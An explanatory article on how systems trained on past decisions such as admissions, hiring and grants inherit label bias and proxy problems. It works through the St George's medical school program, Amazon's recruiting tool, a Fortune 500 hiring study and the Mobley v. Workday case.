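# Learning from historical decisions as proxies for intended values

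## Recorded decisions, intended standards and the gap between them

Many organisations make the same kind of decision thousands of times, such as whom to admit, hire or release, which claim to pay, or which comment to take down, and they keep a record of each one. Learning from historical decisions means using those records to build a computer system. Designers usually train the system to give the answers that people gave before. Recently, some have also shown a language model old cases as precedents for deciding new ones. The practice goes back at least to a medical school's admissions program of 1979, and by 2026 it included language models that decide refund requests.

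Learning from past decisions is attractive because few organisations can write down everything they want from a decision, but nearly all have kept examples. Those examples can differ from what the organisation is aiming for. An organisation's *intended standard* is the rule or value it means its decisions to serve, whether or not anyone has written it down. Its *record* is its collection of past cases, each with its facts and the decision or outcome that someone entered for it. Besides the standard, a record reflects the prejudices and mistakes of the people who decided and the effects of a heavy caseload, and it has blanks where nobody looked. A system that learns from the record can pick up any of this.

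### From past cases to a working system

The usual method is supervised learning. Designers put past cases in a table with one row per case. Most columns hold *features*, which are facts about the case such as an applicant's income or exam grades. One column holds the *label*, the entry the system has to predict. In training, a program with many adjustable numbers predicts the label for each row, compares its prediction with the actual entry, and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many passes, the result is a formula that predicts a new case's label from its features.

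Designers keep some rows out of the training, perhaps a fifth, and test the finished system on them. When the labels are past decisions, the *agreement rate* is the share of cases in which the system's decision matches the recorded one. This test catches a system that has only memorised its training rows. But the held-back rows come from the same files as the rest, so if the clerks who filled in those files were unfair or careless, the test cases have the same faults, and designers can't detect them from the agreement rate.

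What a system learns depends on what its training labels record. A label may record a decision that someone took, such as an admission or a refusal, and training a system to reproduce such decisions is *imitation*. It may record a later event, such as a borrower repaying a loan or a defendant missing a court date, and training on that is *outcome prediction*. Or it may record a judgement made only to train a system, as when a firm pays people to mark toxic comments. The review *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports that in language tasks, developers typically combine annotators' labels by majority vote. The combined label is the same whether the annotators split three to two or agreed unanimously.

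A textbook chapter, *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, also distinguishes imitation from outcome prediction, and both from an older kind of automation in which programmers turn written rules into code. Its example of imitation is software that grades essays as human graders did.

Designers use labels like these as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that matters but that nobody has measured. They do so because the true answer is often unavailable. A court would have to release every defendant to learn how each would behave, and a hospital would have to withhold treatment to learn how every illness progresses without it.

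### The grants office

Suppose a grants office has had 500 applicants from each of two districts, A and B, and 60% of each group qualified under the rules the office intended to apply. Its clerks approved 90% of the qualified applicants from district A but only 60% of those from district B. They approved 10% of the unqualified applicants from each district.

| | District A | District B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
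| Qualified, approved | 270 | 180 | 450 |
| Qualified, refused | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| Unqualified, approved | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Unqualified, refused | 180 | 180 | 360 |
| Decisions that match the standard | 450 (90%) | 360 (72%) | 810 (81%) |

If the office trains a system that copies the clerks' decisions perfectly, the system will agree with the record 100% of the time and with the intended standard 81% of the time. A system that applied the standard without error would agree with the record only 81% of the time, because it would differ from the clerks in exactly the 190 cases they got wrong. Anyone who chooses between the two systems by their agreement with the record will therefore pick the copy.

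A partial repair also lowers the agreement rate. If a designer changes the copy only so that it approves the 120 qualified applicants from district B whom the clerks refused, its match with the standard rises from 81% to 93%. Its agreement with the clerks falls from 100% to 88%, which the office's dashboard would show as a loss of accuracy.

The legal scholar Cofone (2025) argues in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* that accuracy is always relative to the quantity a designer chose to predict, so a fall in measured accuracy may be a gain on the quantity that matters. He is objecting to a common view in industry and academia that such a loss is a sacrifice made for fairness. The arithmetic above supports him, but only because the example stipulates who is qualified. A real office that saw only its own record could not tell the 120 wrongful refusals from 120 correct ones, and would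 need some evidence from outside that record.

The clerks made two sorts of error. They approved one in ten unqualified applicants regardless of district, which is plain error. Their treatment of qualified applicants depended on the district, which is *label bias*, a gap between the label and the intended standard that differs systematically between groups or kinds of case. In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) count a label that is a consequence of the true quantity as unbiased if it is independent of group among people for whom the true quantity is the same. Here the probability of approval for a qualified applicant is 0.9 in one district and 0.6 in the other, so the label is biased. They also warn that evaluating against the biased label hides the resulting unfairness.

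A perfect copy is a limiting case, because real clerks err partly at random and no formula can predict random errors. Suppose the features show only the district and whether the applicant meets the rules. The system can then at best estimate the chance of approval: 90% for qualified applicants in district A, 60% for qualified applicants in district B, and 10% for everyone else. The effect on new decisions depends on how the office uses those estimates.

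- If it approves everyone whose estimated chance is above half, it approves all 600 qualified applicants and nobody else. The bias disappears.
- Had the clerks approved 45% of qualified applicants from district B instead of 60%, the same cut-off would refuse all 300 of them.
- If the office has money for only 300 grants and ranks applicants by their estimates, all 300 go to district A. The clerks had split their approvals 290 to 200.

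*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that a model trained for accuracy on a biased outcome, such as rearrest, will treat traits correlated with being Black as signs of risk, and that most such decision-making models should therefore be more biased than their data. The grants office example supports a weaker claim. Training can amplify the bias, and a cut-off or a ranking is enough to cause this, but the same training can also leave the bias unchanged or average it away.

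Deleting the district column helps only if the district can't be inferred from the rest of the data. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, tested the equivalent for gender on 1,112 real applications to a master's program in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20 points. The researchers treated those scores as the truth, then deliberately biased them by adding a bonus averaging *b* points to each man's score and subtracting the same amount from each woman's, with *b* ranging from 0 to 2.5. They trained models on the biased scores without a gender column, using a standard text-embedding model to turn the essays, letters, résumés and transcripts into long lists of numbers.

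Those numbers gave gender away almost perfectly. Shown one man and one woman, a model working from them could tell which was which 99.6% of the time. To measure the damage, the researchers made a male-presenting and a female-presenting version of each application, changing names, pronouns and similar cues, and compared the predicted scores. Their formula for the average gap is

gap = gap without the added bias + 2*b* × 0.91,

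where 2*b* is the advantage they had planted and 0.91 is how far the edits moved the estimated probability that the applicant was a man. In other words, about nine tenths of the planted advantage came through. At the largest setting that adds 4.55 points, on a scale where most applicants had scored between 10 and 17.

The bias in this experiment was simple and artificial, and prejudice in real files may be less uniform. Even with the original scores, the models rated the male versions slightly lower, by 0.64 points (±0.56). Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed some relevant facts that correlate with gender, so the models used gender as a substitute. An unfair prediction therefore does not prove that the labels were unfair. They propose letting the model see only scores on criteria that experts picked in advance, such as coursework and work experience. In their tests, this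 reduced the disparities and improved the quality of the admitted group.

### Five sources of target variable bias

The grants office went wrong before any training began, when it chose its clerks' approvals as the thing to predict. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) separate that choice from training the model. They argue that every predictive system involves a measurement step, in which designers decide what recorded quantity will stand for the one they care about, and a prediction step, in which they train a model to predict the recorded quantity. Held-back data can check the prediction but not the measurement, since nobody has recorded the true quantity to compare against.

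They use the name target variable bias for systematic differences between the quantity experts care about and the label that stands for it, and they list five sources:

- Outcome measurement error: the recorded quantity differs systematically from the one that matters, as when a manager's reviews stand for job performance.
- Intervention effects: the past decision changed the outcome, so that a pupil who passed thanks to a tutor looks in the data like one who never needed help.
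- Selective labels: the outcome exists only for people whom an earlier decision-maker treated in a certain way, as a court can see who reoffends on bail only among those it released.
- Selection bias: people's characteristics influenced those earlier decisions, so some groups are over- or under-represented among the recorded outcomes.
- Confounding: something outside the data, such as what a social worker heard on the telephone, influenced both the decision and the outcome.

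Measurement error can affect any label, but the other four problems arise only where the decision influences what happens next. If the grants office stopped imitating past decisions and trained a system to predict which funded projects succeed, the labels, at least, would no longer reflect its clerks' opinions about district B. But the office would be exposed to all five problems, because it has no results for the projects it never funded.

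A quick way to look for such problems is the Oracle Test, which Guerdan and colleagues take from earlier work by Chouldechova and others. It involves imagining a model that predicts the label perfectly and considering what would still be worrying about it. In the grants office example, the perfect copy is such a model, and it still makes 190 wrong decisions. A more demanding check is to train a model on one proxy and see how well its predictions fit several others that experts consider reasonable. Researchers often do neither. Five of the methods that Guerdan and colleagues review for combining human and machine judgement assume outright that the label and the true target are the same.

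### Proxies for facts and proxies for values

When a court uses arrest as a proxy for offending, whether the person committed an offence is a matter of fact, even if nobody ever finds out. Cofone shows from a series of studies that police arrest Black suspects more readily than white ones, so a model can predict arrests accurately and still misjudge who will offend. More arrest data of the same kind would not correct this error, though another kind of evidence might in principle.

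A past hire used as a proxy for merit is different, because it stands for what Cofone calls a "normative fact", in this case who *ought* to count as a good employee. However good its data, an employer cannot look that up until someone has said what the job should reward, and two honest managers may disagree about it. The grants office example supplied a definite meaning for "qualified", but many real organisations have never agreed on one. A model trained on their files will learn an average of the standards applied by whoever happened to make the decisions.

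Designers can choose a label, a formula or written rules to give a system its *specification*, the statement of the goal it is to pursue. Rules don't copy old prejudice unless somebody writes it into them, but they also have gaps. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes how a US state used software to decide which ill people should get a caregiver. The assessment included a field for foot problems, and an assessor entered that one person had none because that person was an amputee. A human reading the file would have understood the purpose of the question. Organisations turn to examples partly because nobody can foresee every such case.

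### Goodhart's law

The proxies discussed so far were bad from the start, but a proxy can also start out good and get worse with use. This is known as *Goodhart's law*, a term that comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks could not control inflation directly, so they began setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. There are several ways to measure money, and each bank tended to pick the measure that had moved most steadily with national income in cash terms, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the turmoil of 1973–74 could explain part of that, but the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

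At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart proposed a law that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". In his later account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls it a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He also gives two reasons why it so often holds. People affected by a target change their behaviour to meet it, and the authorities who set the target have an interest in showing success, so they may overlook the manipulation.

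Goodhart's law is usually quoted in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That is too strong as a universal statement, and Goodhart's "tend to" is safer. Some measures stay reliable as targets, particularly when faking them is more trouble than the reward is worth.

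Goodhart himself has since applied the law to machine learning. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) model people who know the published formula that will score them and who can, with some effort or expense, alter the facts it uses. The formula fits the clean historical data well, but the next group of people adjusts whatever it weights most heavily, and the predictions come out too high. In the grants office, a system might learn that successful applicants usually attached a letter from a local charity. Once applicants discovered this, they would all attach one, and the office could no longer learn much from the letter about who qualified. A program that searches by itself for whatever scores highest can produce the same result without anyone trying to cheat.

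## St George's medical school: a program written to match its selectors

In the 1980s St George's Hospital Medical School in London received about 2,000 applications a year for 150 places. Staff invited roughly a quarter of applicants to an interview and made offers to about 70% of those interviewed, so most of those rejected never had an interview. These figures come from *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial published nine days after the official report on the case. A later retelling, IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, gives 2,500 applications a year for the 1970s.

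Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean, was one of the assessors who read the forms. The reading took a lot of time, and he thought a computer could do it. He also hoped to remove inconsistencies between readers. He studied how he and his colleagues made their choices, then wrote a program to mimic them. He kept adjusting its rules and weights by hand until its results matched the panel's gradings. The program was still imitating the panel, although a modern system would make these adjustments automatically during training.

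In 1979 the program and the human assessors both graded the applicants, with 90–95% agreement. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening.

### How the score worked

People applied to British universities through the Universities Central Council on Admissions (UCCA), whose form had no question about race. The program still used race, relying on a classification of each applicant as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian" based on surname and place of birth. Such classification is partly guesswork. When two raters sorted surnames into European and non-European for a later study, *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* (McManus, Richards and colleagues, 1995), they disagreed about 6% of the time.

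Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, found out about this by chance. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls walking past an open office door in November 1986 and seeing an administrator, William Evans, entering application forms. The screen showed questions about the applicant's gender and ethnicity. Collier asked Evans to enter the applicant as a white man, and the score was 19. When Evans changed the same applicant to a non-white woman at Collier's request, the score was 37. Evans explained that the first score would lead to an interview and the second to a rejection.

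A high score was therefore bad. IEEE Spectrum reports the commission's finding the other way round, as up to 15 points "off" for a non-European name and an average of three off for women. The sizes fit Collier's memory exactly, though, since 15 + 3 = 18 and 37 − 19 = 18. In simplified form, the rule was

score = points for everything else + 15 if classed as non-Caucasian + 3 if female,

and the school invited applicants whose scores fell below a cut-off.

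Suppose the cut-off was 30. A white man with 20 points for everything else would get an interview. A man with the same record and a Nigerian surname would have 35 points and would not. If his record were strong enough to score only 12, his total would be 27 and he would still get an interview. The penalty decided the outcome only for people near the cut-off, so a committee that looked at a few outstanding or hopeless applicants could easily have missed it.

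Collier and a colleague, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced the Race Relations Act 1976. IEEE Spectrum reports that they heard of an internal review and went to the commission about that, but Collier's first-hand account is more reliable. The commission published its report in February 1988. It found that St George's had directly discriminated on racial grounds, and that as many as 60 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or race. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, describes all 60 as non-Caucasian, but Lowry and Macpherson, writing at the time, include women.

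The 60 applicants refused were 3% of the 2,000, but they came mostly or entirely from a small group. McManus and colleagues report that people with non-European surnames made up 11% of applicants to British medical schools in 1981 and 23% in 1986. If St George's received similar shares, it had between about 220 and 460 such applicants a year, and 60 refusals would be between 13% and 27% of them.

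### Agreement as an acceptance test

Administrators at St George's took the 1979 comparison as proof that the program could replace the human readers. They wanted the same selections with less work, and the close match was evidence that the program would make the same selections. But it was evidence that the program chose well only if the panel chose well, and nobody had tested the panel. The grants office's perfect copy had the same weakness.

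It isn't certain what the 90-95% figure measured. Lowry and Macpherson call it a "90-95% correlation" with the panel's gradings, while IEEE Spectrum restates this as agreement 90 to 95 percent of the time. Correlation measures how closely two sets of grades rise and fall together, so it can be high even when a fair number of applicants end up on different sides of the cut-off.

Suppose it was a true agreement rate. It would still look better than it was, because the panel turned down three applicants in four. A program that rejected everybody would have agreed with the panel 75% of the time. One that picked a quarter of the forms at random would have agreed 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). A standard correction for this is Cohen's kappa:

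kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

At St George's, agreement between the program and the selectors was between 0.73 and 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance, so the program copied their decisions well.

The bigger problem is that the figure was almost useless for detecting discrimination. If Franglen had deleted both penalties, at most 60 of 2,000 applicants would have gained an interview. With a fixed number of interviews, as many others would have lost theirs, so at most 6% of decisions would have changed. The school already accepted a mismatch of 5–10%. Where the panel had itself marked someone down for a foreign name, deleting the penalty would have made the match worse, so anyone tuning the program for agreement would have had a reason to restore it.

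Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program only reproduced existing bias. Given how Franglen built it, they are probably right about where the penalties came from, but the agreement figure doesn't prove that the program added no bias. A mismatch of 5–10% is 100 to 200 applicants a year, so the program could have treated minority applicants noticeably worse than the panel did, or noticeably better. Collier remembers that when Franglen heard the program was illegal, he replied, "It used to be worse." He might have meant the human panel or an earlier version of his code.

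The program copied the selectors faithfully, but it applied the same penalty every time. When people read the forms, an applicant's chances presumably depended on who read theirs, and some readers may have had no prejudice at all. Once the program did all the screening, the school also no longer produced the human gradings it would have needed to repeat the 1979 comparison.

Collier's check on the office computer was a far better test for this purpose. He changed only the sex and ethnicity on an application, much as Isley and colleagues later did with their edited applications. The check took a few minutes and needed no past decisions.

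### "Derived from data"

People inside the school had several chances to catch the problem. According to Collier, a senior committee reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong. In 1984 Evans, who operated the program, told his line manager that it discriminated. The manager told him to keep the matter confidential because, according to an internal memo, Collier might hear of it and had a "known interest in racial questions".

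IEEE Spectrum describes a further review, in which staff worried about the lack of diversity among successful applicants noticed that the program gave weight to names and places of birth. Franglen assured them that these rules came from data on previous admissions and would have only marginal effects. The school contradicted this account, claiming, as Younge reports, that it had no idea the program contained a racial element and that nobody had raised the point when the program came up for review. Lowry and Macpherson report the commission's criticism that many staff did not know what was in the program and that those who did know failed to report the bias.

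If Franglen did give that answer, it would have worked because it made the rules sound like findings. A reviewer who suspected him of writing his own prejudices into the code would learn that he had taken the rules from files of the panel's past decisions, which was apparently true. But a pattern linking foreign names to rejection showed only how the panel had treated people with foreign names, and the reviewers needed to know whether that treatment was right.

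In *The selection of medical students at British universities in 1996 and 1997* (1998), an analysis for the Council of Heads of Medical Schools, the psychologist Chris McManus treats a selection criterion as valid if assessors can measure it reliably and it predicts how people will eventually perform. A-level grades, from the exams that British pupils take at 18, meet this standard because they predict results in medical school, but it is hard to see how a surname could meet it. Lowry and Macpherson reject one possible excuse in this case, that some doctors from overseas spoke poor English, because everyone affected had applied on the UCCA form and would have had a good command of the language.

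Calling the effect "marginal" was also misleading. It was small as a share of all applications, but it determined whether the applicant on Evans's screen was interviewed or rejected.

### What can be said for the school

St George's had a better record on race than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, although the Royal Free had 16%. Someone who looked only at these percentages would have picked Westminster to investigate.

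The comparison is weaker than it looks, because minority applicants did not apply to every school in equal numbers. CHMS makes this criticism of the discrimination claims of the mid-1980s, which were based on the make-up of the student body without accounting for that of the applicants. The criticism applies equally to a school that cites its student body in its defence. St George's could not have compared its students with its applicants at the time, because nobody collected applicants' ethnic origin.

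Younge explains the healthy totals more specifically. At St George's, 37% of non-Caucasian entrants had come in through clearing, the scheme that fills leftover university places after exam results are out, compared with 11% of Caucasian entrants. Many minority students had evidently got good enough grades to enter by this second route, which made the first route appear to be working. The clearing figures were also some of the best evidence the school had that its initial screening was missing able people, because they depended on exam results and not on the panel's opinions.

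Franglen's wish for consistency deserves some credit. Lowry and Macpherson concede that weeding out applicants at the early stages "can be a fairly random process", and a fixed formula always gives the same form the same score. Models of human judges can also outperform the judges they copy, as the research on bail shows. But consistency removes only random error, and the penalty for a foreign name was systematic.

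The strongest point in the program's favour, though nobody intended it, is that investigators could read the selection rule because Franglen had written it down. CHMS calls the case unusual because the code made the accusation easy to prove. The study by McManus and colleagues shows how much harder discrimination is to prove when people decide in their heads. They collected the forms of 6,901 applicants for entry in 1991 and tested thirty possible predictors of success. White applicants had 1.46 times the odds of acceptance of comparable minority applicants. A non-European surname predicted rejection better than ethnic origin did, and once the researchers took surname into account, ethnic origin did not improve the prediction. From this they inferred that selectors were using names to identify minority applicants. Minority applicants' disadvantage was statistically significant at 12 of 28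 schools. The argument is careful, but an admissions dean could still dispute it, whereas nobody could dispute the 15 points written into the program.

A written rule helps only if someone reads it, and this one had been in use for years before Collier happened to walk past.

### The repair

The commission could have served St George's with a formal non-discrimination notice, but chose not to. The school cooperated with the inquiry, tried to trace people who might have suffered, and offered places to three applicants it had turned down. A minister told Parliament on 29 February 1988 that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures (Hansard, 1988). Younge adds that it scrapped the program. Collier's colleagues ostracised him, and some told him he had lost any chance of a professorship. He became a professor several years later and eventually received a public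 apology.

Lowry and Macpherson list the commission's main recommendations:

- Everyone who takes part in a selection process that uses a computer program is responsible for finding out what the program contains.
- Staff involved in selection should have training in the risk of discrimination.
- No one person should have sole responsibility for any stage.
- The UCCA form should ask about racial origin.

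The commission recommended the last of these, though IEEE Spectrum reports it as a mandate. UCCA began collecting applicants' ethnic origin in autumn 1989, partly because of the inquiry. The editorial's writers found it ironic that protecting minority applicants should require identifying them on the form. Identifying them was necessary because leaving race off the old form had not stopped the panel or the program from inferring it from names, and had made it impossible to count rejections by race. McManus and colleagues later proposed hiding applicants' names from selectors until the interview. A school can hide names and still record ethnic origin separately for monitoring.

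None of the recommendations deals directly with what the panel had been doing before 1979. When St George's dropped the program, people went back to doing the first reading, and later figures for the school are mixed. CHMS gives odds ratios that compare white applicants' odds of an offer with those of minority applicants, after allowing for grades and other background. A ratio of 1 means no disadvantage. For St George's the ratio was 1.17 for 1991 entry, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.78 to 1.77, so there may have been no disadvantage that year. It was 1.47 (1.07 to 2.04) for 1996 and 1.91 (1.29 to 2.81) for 1997. The apparent rise may not be real, because the intervals overlap and the 1991 figure used surnames and slightly different background variables. McManus also had no data on interviews or on grades in the exams pupils take at 16, and he describes the result as disadvantage, which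 is not by itself proof of discrimination. But the disadvantage was statistically significant in both later years, a decade after the school dropped its program.

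## Hiring tools that learn from past hires

Geoffrey Franglen wrote the penalties in the St George's program by hand, but a generation later similar penalties appeared in an Amazon hiring tool without anyone writing them. Dastin (2018) described the project for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, published that October and based on anonymous accounts from five people who knew about it. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people built programs to read résumés and give candidates one to five stars. The team made 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés.

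Amazon trained the models on résumés it had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 the company realised that their ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to skills that most applicants shared, such as knowing a particular programming language, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

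A shortage of women in the data, which is how Dastin explains the bias, isn't enough to cause it. Suppose 900 men and 100 women had applied and Amazon had hired 10% of each. A model trained to predict whom Amazon hired wouldn't learn to mark down the word "women's", because applicants with that word did as well as anyone else. The bias could arise if recruiters had hired women at a lower rate than similar men, or if the team scored candidates by their resemblance to earlier ones, since words that were rare in the old files would then count against people. Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, favours the second explanation. Dastin doesn't report which label the team used, so either could be right.

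Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but Dastin's sources said the models could still find other discriminatory ways to sort people. By early 2017 the company had disbanded the team. Bias was only part of the reason. The models also recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, and their results were almost random. One source said that a much reduced version was still used for chores such as removing duplicate profiles.

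Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". According to Dastin's sources, recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that they had looked. Nobody has shown publicly that a particular woman was denied a job because of the tool.

### How a model recovers a deleted attribute

Suppose an employer's recruiters hired 20% of the men who applied and 10% of equally qualified women. The employer deletes gender and the word "women's" from its files, then trains a model to predict whom the recruiters hired. The labels still reflect the lower hiring rate for women, so anything that helps separate women from men will reduce the model's error, and training will give it some weight.

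Suppose netball appears on 20% of women's résumés and 1% of men's. Among 200 women and 800 men, 40 women and 8 men list it. The recruiters hired about 12% of these 48 people, compared with 18% of everyone else. A model trained on these decisions therefore gives netball a negative weight, even though no recruiter cared about it.

Weaker clues add up. Before counting any of them, the odds that an applicant is a woman are 1 to 4. A term that is twice as common on women's résumés doubles those odds. Five such terms, if they occur independently within each sex, multiply the odds by 32, to 8 to 1, which is a probability of 89%. The best prediction for that applicant is then

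0.89 × 10% + 0.11 × 20% = 11.1%.

For an applicant with five terms that are twice as common among men, the same calculation gives 19.9%, so nearly all of the original gap between 10% and 20% has returned. If the employer notices and deletes one of the five female-linked terms, the first applicant's prediction rises only to 12%. The model can produce much the same result by adding up many small weights, without ever calculating anyone's gender.

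With 50,000 terms to check, an employer is unlikely to find every clue by hand. In the public-policy admissions experiment described earlier, a model could identify applicants' gender from their files almost perfectly, which shows how many clues ordinary documents contain. Some of these clues also indicate ability, so deleting them all would make the predictions worse. But if the recruiters had hired equally qualified men and women at the same rate, the model would have given netball no weight, however clearly it indicated gender. Changing what the model learns from is therefore a more promising repair than deleting clues.

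### Interviewing people in order to learn about them

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tried this in *Hiring as Exploration*, using a Fortune 500 company's records of 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019. The applications were for jobs in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants on their written applications alone, and the company hired about one in ten of the people it interviewed.

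One common way to build a screening model is to predict whom recruiters interviewed. Another is to count everyone they turned away as a failure. Li and colleagues avoided both because each assumes the recruiters decided correctly. They trained only on people the company had interviewed, and their label was whether it then hired them. This label is an outcome of the recruiters' decisions, but it also depends on the hiring team's decisions, so it still reflects any prejudice on that team. Li and colleagues accept this, and claim only to improve the company's choices by its own criteria.

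Firms often train a model once on past results and keep using it unchanged. Li and colleagues began with such a model, built from the applications of 2016 and 2017, but they report no results for leaving it alone. They compared the company's recruiters with two versions that kept learning during 2018 and early 2019:

- The *updated model* selected the applicants with the best predicted chance of a hire. After every 100 applicants, the researchers added the available results to its training data and retrained it.
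- The *bonus model* worked in the same way, but applicants with unfamiliar characteristics got extra points.

The bonus addresses a weakness of ordinary prediction. If a model gives an unfamiliar group low scores, the firm interviews nobody from it and never gets the results that might correct the scores. Li and colleagues used the formula

score = estimated chance of a hire + 1.96 × uncertainty.

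They calculated the uncertainty from all of an applicant's recorded characteristics together. With a single yes-or-no characteristic, their formula reduces to

uncertainty = √(share of past interviewees in the other group ÷ number in the applicant's own group).

Suppose a company has interviewed 2,500 people, 100 of them with theatre degrees, and hired 8% of the theatre graduates and 12% of the others. The uncertainty for a theatre graduate is √(0.96 ÷ 100), or about 0.098, which makes the bonus 0.19. The bonus for anyone else is about 0.01.

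| | Theatre graduate | Anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.08 + 0.19 = 0.27 | 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.13 |
| After 900 more theatre graduates, if their hire rate stays at 8% | 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13 | 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14 |
| After 900 more theatre graduates, if their hire rate turns out to be 15% | 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 | 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14 |

Without the bonus, the company would compare 8% with 12% and stop interviewing theatre graduates. The bonus leads the company to interview enough of them to find out whether 8% was a fair estimate, and it shrinks as the company gathers evidence.

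In the real data, the two models selected very different groups. Each had to choose as many people as the recruiters had.

| | All applicants | Recruiters' choices | Updated model | Bonus model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic | 13% | 9% | 4% | 24% |
| White | 29% | 34% | 40% | 33% |
| Asian | 58% | 57% | 56% | 43% |
| Women | 34% | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Hired, or estimated to be hired, after an interview | – | 10% | 32% | 27% |

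The updated model roughly tripled the hiring yield, the share of interviews that lead to a hire, but more than halved the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic. The bonus model had a slightly lower yield than the updated model, but its share of Black and Hispanic interviewees was well above the recruiters'. Both models chose more women than the recruiters did, so learning from past hires does not always disadvantage women the way it did at Amazon.

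### How good are the yield estimates?

The recruiters' 10% is a direct count, but the models' figures are estimates because the company never interviewed many of the applicants the models selected. Li and colleagues weighted each interviewed applicant to represent similar applicants whom the recruiters had passed over. For example, if recruiters interviewed 4 of 20 similar applicants, each of the 4 counts five times. If one of the 4 was hired, the estimated yield for all 20 is 25%.

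This works only if the recruiters weren't acting on information missing from the data, such as a weakness they saw in the other 16. Li and colleagues think recruiters were unlikely to have such information because they worked from standardised online forms, although they could see which university someone had attended and the models had only broader categories. Li and colleagues also tested this using the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters, some of whom were much stricter than others. If recruiters were good at spotting hidden strengths and weaknesses, the applicants who got past the strict ones should have done better at interview, but they did not.

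Two other comparisons do not use the weighting. The first covers only people the company interviewed, ranked once by the updated model and once by a model of the recruiters' preferences. Among people whom only one model placed in the top half, the company had hired 17% of the updated model's picks and 7% of the recruiter model's. The second covers applicants who got an interview only because they happened to be assigned a lenient recruiter. The company hired about 8.5% of those with high scores on the updated model and 5.6% of those with low scores. For the bonus model, the figures were about 8.5% and 6.3%. These gaps also favour the models, but they are small relative to their standard errors. The case for a threefold improvement therefore depends mostly on the weighting.

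Being hired is also only a proxy for doing good work. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for 180 of the people hired. Those the recruiters' preferences favoured were, if anything, less likely to get a top rating, but the sample is too small and selective to be conclusive.

The researchers also tested removing race, ethnicity and gender from the bonus model, a step meant to prevent unequal treatment. This took away much of the gain in Black and Hispanic representation. Their share of those selected fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' 9%, while the Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. Estimated yield fell slightly. The model had used the deleted columns to help identify Black and Hispanic applicants as less familiar and Asian applicants as more familiar, so removing them changed who received the bonus.

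A quota produced a lower yield. When Li and colleagues made an ordinary model's choices match the make-up of the applicant pool, only about 10% of those choices would have led to a hire. They attribute this to timing, because the quota required about one Black or Hispanic interviewee from every 100 applicants, however strong that group was.

The company never used either model to choose interviewees. The researchers could add a result to the training data only when a model and a recruiter had picked the same person, which limited what the models could learn. They found no sign that the models learned over the 16 months, so the evidence that exploration improves what the models learn comes from simulations. In one simulation, the researchers steadily raised the hire rate of Black applicants until all of them would have got the job. The bonus model shifted towards Black applicants much sooner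 than the updated model did.

### Mobley v. Workday

Unlike Li and colleagues, who could see the company's records and had trained the models themselves, rejected applicants usually don't know what an employer's records contain or how its hiring models were trained. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers using Workday's software and was rejected every time.

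In *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarises Mobley's claims about training. Mobley alleges that one tool, the Workday Assessment Connector, can detect that an employer disfavours members of a protected group and "decrease the rate at which it recommends those candidates". The tool would then be imitating the employer's past choices. He also alleges that the algorithms "are only trained on incumbent employees at a company", which would lead them to favour people who resemble existing staff. No court has found that either allegation is true.

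Workday denies discriminating. Its lawyers told Lin that the connector only gives employers access to other companies' AI features, but they offered no evidence for this at the hearing. Workday says another tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a job advertisement with those in an application. By this description, the tool compares applicants with the job rather than with earlier hires, but it doesn't cover the data used to train the tool. Workday adds that customers can turn off its AI features or ignore them.

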